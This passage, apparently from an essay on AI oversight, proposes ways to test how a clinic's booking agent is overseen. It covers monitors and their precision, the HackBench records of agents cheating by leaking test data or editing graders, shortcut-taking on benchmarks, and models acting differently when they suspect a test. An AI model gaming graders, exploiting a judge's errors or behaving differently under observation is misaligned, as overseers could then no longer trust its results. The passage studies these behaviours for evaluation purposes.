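Heath writes that learned approval recreates the oversight problem in a different form, because the approving models are themselves proxies trained on limited data. Zhou and colleagues accept that their router could become a brittle proxy. Edward Chang's layer relies on legitimate authority, which is hard to identify if, for example, the institution giving approval is the one committing fraud. Chang proposes checking whether the authority followed proper procedure, is answerable to anyone, and shows signs of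 being controlled by wrongdoers, but somebody has to judge those things too.

A model can learn to judge reasoning steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model to check each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer was right, and rewarded it only for predicting correctly. With about 3,200 examples, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in reasoning, better than every other trained step judge in the comparison. The result supports the objection, because the training used no separate standard for good steps. It also supports the defenders' claim that a simple objective can produce judgement it doesn't describe. But the method needs final answers that someone can check, and a year of bookings doesn't have one.

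So the objection is right that all of these proposals need standards, but another judge can still help. Suppose the agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 bookings and a reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving 20. If a second reviewer catches 80% of those 20, only 4 remain. Neither reviewer needs a perfect standard, and the clinic doesn't have to keep adding reviewers forever. But the second reviewer must have different blind spots from the first. A model trained on the first reviewer's verdicts may miss all 20.

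Judging a plan can also be easier than making one. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they let an overseer approve plans she could not have devised herself. For example, a nurse may see at once that a diary leaves no room for emergencies, although she would need hours to draw up a better one.

The objection is strongest where the judge's verdict becomes the reward, because training then reinforces behaviour that exploits the judge's errors. Step rewards and approval both work this way, and training one step at a time removes only some of the ways to exploit them. Neth's managers and Ruth Chang's human choosers are less exposed, as long as nobody trains the agent on their decisions. The router and the governance layer would be more exposed if developers trained the agent to get past them.

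People also learned their standards from somewhere, and that is no reason for a clinic to do without managers. The final judges at the clinic are people who answer to patients, courts and regulators. They may judge badly, but a patient can complain to them about a harm that no one had thought to list, and they can change the agent's objective in response.

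## How the alternatives could be tested

A booking agent that managers can overrule might still get worse results than one left to optimise a well-chosen score on its own. To find out, a clinic would need to test how reliable the alarms that alert its managers are, and compare the results of the two arrangements.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 sessions and 2% go badly (the base rate). A monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

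| | Bad sessions | Other sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 180 of 670, or 27%. Researchers often combine the two in a single figure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

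This monitor's F1 is 0.41. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a monitor cannot score well just by flagging everything. If this monitor flagged all 10,000 sessions, its recall would be 100%, its precision 2% and its F1 0.04.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the sessions were bad, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, but if one session in a thousand were bad, fewer than 2% would be. Testing a monitor on equal numbers of good and bad sessions will therefore make it look far more precise than it will be in use. Shukla's monitor, tuned to catch 95% of anomalies, had a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. At those rates, it would raise 190 correct alarms and 735 false ones in these 10,000 sessions.

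A precision of 27% may be good enough. If a manager needs 15 minutes to check an alarm, checking 670 alarms takes about 168 hours and uncovers 180 bad sessions. Reading 670 randomly chosen sessions would take just as long and uncover about 13. F1 is a poor guide to whether the checking is worthwhile, because it weights precision and recall equally, while for the clinic a missed urgent case is much worse than 15 wasted minutes.

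### Finding one command among hundreds

Monitors that read whole records have a harder task than counting, because the evidence may be one line in a very long text. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes HackBench, a test of this task that researchers at Meta released in October. It contains 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research, all of which include some cheating. In some, the agent adds the test data to its training data, and in others it edits the grading program to keep only the best result instead of the average. The records have a median length of over a million characters and a median of 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one. The monitor has to identify the cheating commands by number.

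| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

These figures are percentages. Even the best F1 is lower than the precision and recall beside it, because Li and colleagues calculate all three for each record and then average them. A monitor that has high precision but low recall on some records, and the reverse on others, gets respectable averages for both but a low F1 on each record.

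The table doesn't show how many false alarms these models would raise at the clinic. Precision here means the share of flagged commands that really cheat, but every session in HackBench contains cheating, whereas a monitor in ordinary use would mostly read honest sessions.

Only 41 of the records contain cheating that arose naturally. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, and then in only a few ways, so the researchers made the other 128 cases. For each one, they took a real record and had GLM-5.2 insert commands that carried out one of eight kinds of cheating, then alter later outputs to match. Two other models audited the results, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed.

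Inserted cases are valuable because somebody knows the right answer. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), researchers generated 20 clean bundles of financial audit documents and 100 with exactly one error each. The bundles with errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones, which the researchers could discover only because they had inserted the errors themselves.

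Inserted cheating may differ from natural cheating. It comes from a list, so it leaves out any kind the researchers didn't think of. The original agent's later commands stay the same, so the agent never builds on the cheat or tries to hide it. A monitor might also detect that a different model wrote the inserted lines. For the natural cases, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the candidates before people checked them, so the test is missing any cheating that GPT-5.6 Sol overlooked and may overstate the monitors' recall on natural cheating.

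The clinic's worst problem, the loss of continuity of care, would be even harder to insert into a test. No single command causes it, so a test of whether a monitor detects it has to include months of bookings that are each acceptable on their own.

A monitor can also be right by luck. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) put faults into data pipelines, asked agents to find the cause, and logged which parts of the system each agent inspected. Seven commercial models named the right cause 48% of the time on average. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers came after it had inspected less than half of the relevant evidence. Some of these answers may have been sound, since the grading counts only one route to each cause. Still, a clinic should have its monitor show the bookings behind an alarm, because a monitor that flags every February would be right in any year when February went badly.

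### When is one score enough?

Before paying for a monitor, the clinic might check whether its score needs one. Zhou and colleagues offer a definition of when a single score is an adequate stand-in for human judgement about a type of task. It has four thresholds:

- ρ (rho) is the lowest acceptable agreement between the score's ranking of possible actions and the ranking that people give.
- ε (epsilon) is the highest acceptable chance that the top-scoring action breaks a constraint.
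- δr is the most that the agreement may fall under stress.
- δc is the most that the chance of a broken constraint may rise under stress.

Agreement here means rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Zhou and colleagues do not say which version to use. A common one, Spearman's, is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of actions and d is the difference between an action's two ranks. Take the patient who wants to postpone his wound check. Nurses might rank asking the surgeon's team first, then keeping the date, postponing and cancelling. Suppose the score puts postponing first, then asking, keeping the date and cancelling. The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and the correlation is 0.4.

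The definition translates into a procedure that a clinic could follow:

1. Set the four thresholds before seeing any results.
2. Collect a random sample of ordinary requests, and separate sets for each kind of stress, such as a flu outbreak or callers who lie about who they are.
3. For each request, list the possible actions, including asking, refusing and passing the matter on.
4. Have experienced staff rank the actions and mark any that break a constraint, without seeing the scores.
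5. Calculate the average correlation, and how often the top-scoring action is one that staff marked.
6. Repeat the calculation for each kind of stress, and compare.

Suppose the clinic requires a correlation of at least 0.8 and no more than 1% of broken constraints, and allows a fall of 0.1 and a rise of one percentage point under stress. These are invented results:

| Situations | Average correlation | Top-scoring action breaks a constraint |
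|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.86 | 0.4% |
| Flu outbreak | 0.80 | 0.9% |
| Callers who lie about who they are | 0.52 | 6.0% |

The score passes on ordinary requests and during the outbreak but fails badly with dishonest callers. The definition requires it to work under every kind of stress, so one score is not enough for this job. The clinic could instead narrow the job by letting the agent use the score for bookings and sending every question about identity to a receptionist.

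The clinic would need a large sample. If it tested 300 requests and found no broken constraints, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, it would need to test about 3,000 requests and again find no broken constraints.

An average correlation can also hide serious failures. If the score ranked the actions perfectly for 95% of requests and exactly backwards for the other 5%, the average would still be 0.9. The procedure also tests only the score. The agent that the supplier trains on it may have learned something else, so a clinic that wanted to know about the agent would have to observe its behaviour.

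### A trial of three arrangements

The following trial is the author's own proposal. It compares three ways of running the same booking agent, with the same underlying model in each.

| Arm of the trial | How the agent decides | Where the extra money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | It takes the action with the highest weighted total | Improving and testing the score |
| Several scores | It removes actions that break a constraint, compares the rest on each score, and asks a person when the scores conflict | Staff time to answer questions |
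| Score with a monitor | It uses the single score, but a manager can overrule it after an alarm | Running the monitor and checking alarms |

All three arms should have the same budget, including staff time. Otherwise the monitored agent might do better only because the clinic spent another 168 hours on it. Advocates of the single score should design it, so that nobody can blame its failures on carelessly chosen weights.

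One part of the trial would use pairs of short situations. Zhou and colleagues suggest pairs in which the request looks the same but the context calls for different behaviour. For example, a daughter asks the agent to cancel her mother's appointments. In one version the file records that she may act for her mother, and in the other it does not. The agent should cancel in the first case and check with the mother in the second. An agent that always checks would get half of the cases right, so the trial should give credit only when the agent handles both cases in a pair correctly.

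The measures Zhou and colleagues list for such cases include whether the system recognises the constraints that apply, chooses the right kind of action and notices other people the action affects. They also include how often it refuses or asks unnecessarily. Without that last measure, an arm could look good by passing everything to the staff.

Each agent should attempt each situation several times, because agents are inconsistent. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) notes that in one benchmark of command-line work, about a third of agent-task pairs had both successes and failures across repeated attempts.

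The other part of the trial would run each arm through simulated years. Some choices would have consequences months later, such as a hospital admission after a missed follow-up. The simulator would hide these consequences from the monitor until they occurred, so that it couldn't use hindsight to raise alarms. The agents wouldn't train on them either.

Before the first run, a panel of clinicians and patients would write down what counts as a failed year. A year might fail if a patient suffered serious harm that the clinic could have prevented, or if continuity fell by more than ten percentage points over the year. The panel would also set a limit on needless questions.

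Suppose 20% of years fail under the single score and 10% fail with a monitor. The number of years that each arm needs for the trial to detect this difference is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each arm would therefore need about 200 years, or 600 in all. If the panel wanted the 5% to cover all three comparisons together, each arm would need about 260 years. To tell 20% from 15%, each would need about 900 years.

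No health service will lend 600 clinics to an experiment for a year, so most of the trial has to be simulated. Simulation also gives researchers more control. *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that watch for events over long periods, uses artificial websites because researchers can pause, script and replay them. Replaying a simulated clinic could expose all three arms to the same flu outbreak in the same week, which would remove much of the luck from the comparison.

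Running one simulated clinic 200 times would reveal little about other clinics, however. Running 200 clinics for one year each would be better, provided that they really differed. If the trial instead ran 20 clinics for ten years each, and half of the variation in failures came from differences between the clinics, those 200 years would give only as much information as about 36 independent ones.

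Defenders of optimisation should predict that a single score will do as well as the other arms, at least if its designers have the same budget. Critics should predict that it will fall behind, mostly in years with events its designers had not foreseen. If the monitored arm did better only in ordinary years, that would point more to a poorly designed score than to a limit on scores in general.

### Whether the test measures judgement

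The trial is useful only if it measures good judgement rather than, say, familiarity with medical vocabulary. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The clinic test should include every important part of the job, predict how agents behave in real clinics, and separate judgement from general ability.

Existing AI benchmarks have a poor record of measuring what they claim to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers papers up to 2024, so practice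 may have improved. But people also disagree about how to define judgement, and Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts of such a quality separately.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that weaknesses at different stages of a test multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, only 42% is left:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

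Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and could not estimate the grading stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. It is also unclear what 70% of a quality would mean. The warning is still useful, because designers who check one stage carefully can easily assume that the others are sound.

Some faults in a test are easy to detect. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. The clinic trial should therefore include an agent that leaves every appointment where it is. If that agent passed a third of the cases, the panel would need to rewrite them.

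Two tests of the same trait should also give roughly similar results. Roth and colleagues ran three tests of cheating on the same models and the results did not agree, which suggests that the tests measured different habits. Judgement may also be made up of separate habits. An agent that reliably spots a forged identity might be very bad at noticing a lapse in continuity, and a single score for judgement would hide this.

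### Judges who disagree

The trial relies on people to say which actions were right, and they won't always agree. Simple percentages exaggerate their agreement. Suppose two nurses each approve 90% of an agent's decisions. If they decided at random at those rates, they would agree 82% of the time, so actual agreement of 91% is only halfway from chance to perfection. A chance-corrected measure would put it at 0.5:

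(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate common failings, so the share in the whole field may differ. For a related measure, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for deciding whether to put a system into use. The two people who labelled anomalies in Shukla's workplace logs reached 0.82. In Bean and colleagues' study, pairs of experts reviewed the same 46 benchmark papers, and their agreement averaged only 0.52. This suggests that the clinic's panel would find it hard to agree on something as loosely defined as judgement.

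More training would help judges who were careless or had misunderstood the instructions. But a surgeon and a receptionist may disagree about a wound check because each sees a real consideration that the other gives less weight. Zhou and colleagues warn that averaging away such disagreements discards information a system needs.

The trial could instead sort its cases by whether the judges agree. When nearly all of them agree, the agent would have to give their answer. When they are still divided after discussion, the agent would pass if it recognised the conflict and either asked what to do or chose something that a fair number of them could defend. However, the cases with a definite answer will tend to be the easy ones, so an agent could do well on them without handling hard ones sensibly.

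Judges can agree closely and still be wrong. If they all read the same misleading summary of a session, they may all approve the same bad decision.

### What a simulated clinic leaves out

A simulator contains only the effects its designers put in. If nobody models the hospital's emergency department, an agent can send every difficult patient there and still get good results for the year. Critics make the same complaint about explicit objectives, which also cover only a finite list of effects.

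Using separate teams would reduce the problem. One team could build the simulator, including side effects that it kept secret, while others built the scores and the monitor. The trial would then show whether an arrangement copes with effects its designers did not expect, though the simulator team would still have had to think of them.

Simulated people are another weak point. Caban describes a study that compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points, almost as much as the 10-point difference the clinic trial is meant to detect. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions, and the results were less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. All three arms should therefore face the same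 simulated patients, and the panel should repeat part of the trial with patients played by a different model. If the arms ranked differently in the repeat, the result would depend on the choice of simulator.

A small shadow trial in real clinics could test whether an agent that does well in the simulator also makes proposals that staff accept. The agent would propose each booking and a receptionist would make the actual decision, so a bad proposal would harm nobody. The trial could not show the long-term effects of proposals that the receptionist turned down. Measuring those effects would eventually require letting the agent run a few clinics, with a way to stop it.

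### Tests that models recognise or train for

Models that suspect a test may behave differently, and this distorts the comparison most if suspicion differs between the arms. For example, an agent under a visible monitor has an extra clue that someone is watching. The researchers should therefore count how often models in each arm say they suspect a test. They could also use shadow proposals, since requests from real patients contain fewer signs of a test.

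The trial would also lose its value if it became popular. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen even if no developer cheats. When many developers try to improve on one benchmark, they keep the methods that happen to suit it, and the scores gradually stop reflecting wider ability.

Agents can also find ways to score without the ability in question. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. They first ask whether a benchmark leaves a shortcut within reach, then whether the agent used it, and finally whether the grader gave credit for the result. All three have to hold before they call a score misleading. They measure the damage as

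G = score with the shortcut − score without it

In one task, an agent had to design an efficient sorting method. It submitted an already public design, with no search of its own in the record, and received the full mark of 1.0. Where Shao and colleagues could compare paired scores, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Such comparisons exist for only some tasks, so these figures show how bad the problem can get but can't be used to estimate its average severity.

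The clinic trial could use the same check. If the simulator always put its hidden emergencies on Mondays, an agent might learn to keep Mondays free. Running the agent again with emergencies on random days would show how much of its success depended on that pattern.

Fresh cases are the best protection, but they take a lot of work to write, and AI systems cannot yet write them without help. Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to design benchmarks for other agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 on a benchmark the agent designed alone, which made it almost useless for comparing strong models. When people gave the agent detailed directions and chosen source material for a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9. A single sentence of direction helped much less, and the score was 83.1. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, so the exact scores are unreliable. But Li and colleagues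 conclude that people do not yet know how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth making difficult.

### Does scoring judgement assume what critics deny?

A critic could say that the trial is circular, because its result is a failure rate for each arrangement, and the dispute is about whether a number can capture good judgement.

Part of the answer is that people can count verdicts without having a rule that produces them. McDowell denies that anyone can codify virtue, but he holds that people can recognise what a situation requires. The judges in the trial use that ability when they look at what the agent did and say whether it was wrong. A medical school can likewise count how many trainees fail a supervised year without having a formula for a good doctor. The trial's failure rate would become an objective in the disputed sense only if somebody trained agents to lower it.

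The objection has more force against adding the failures up. If a year with a preventable death and a year with poor continuity each count as one failure, they get equal weight, and critics who think such values share no common measure will rightly object. The researchers could instead report each kind of failure separately and call one arm better only if it did better on some kinds and worse on none. If a monitor prevented harm but reduced the number of patients seen, they would publish both figures and leave the arms unranked. This is less satisfying, and each comparison needs a large sample of its own, but it avoids assuming that the values can be added together.

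A checklist covers only the failures that its designers could imagine, so the panel could have some judges read sampled years without one. These judges would note anything that troubled them before learning which arm had produced the year or how it had scored. Passing would still be weak evidence about situations unlike those in the trial, though a clinic accepts the same risk when it hires a receptionist after a probationary period.

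Open readings would also give the critics a fair chance to make their case. If judges kept finding serious harm in years that scored well on every measure, the defenders would have to explain why their scores did not reflect it. Critics would also have to count it as evidence against their view if the judges found no such harm. Otherwise, their claim could not help the clinic choose between the three arrangements.
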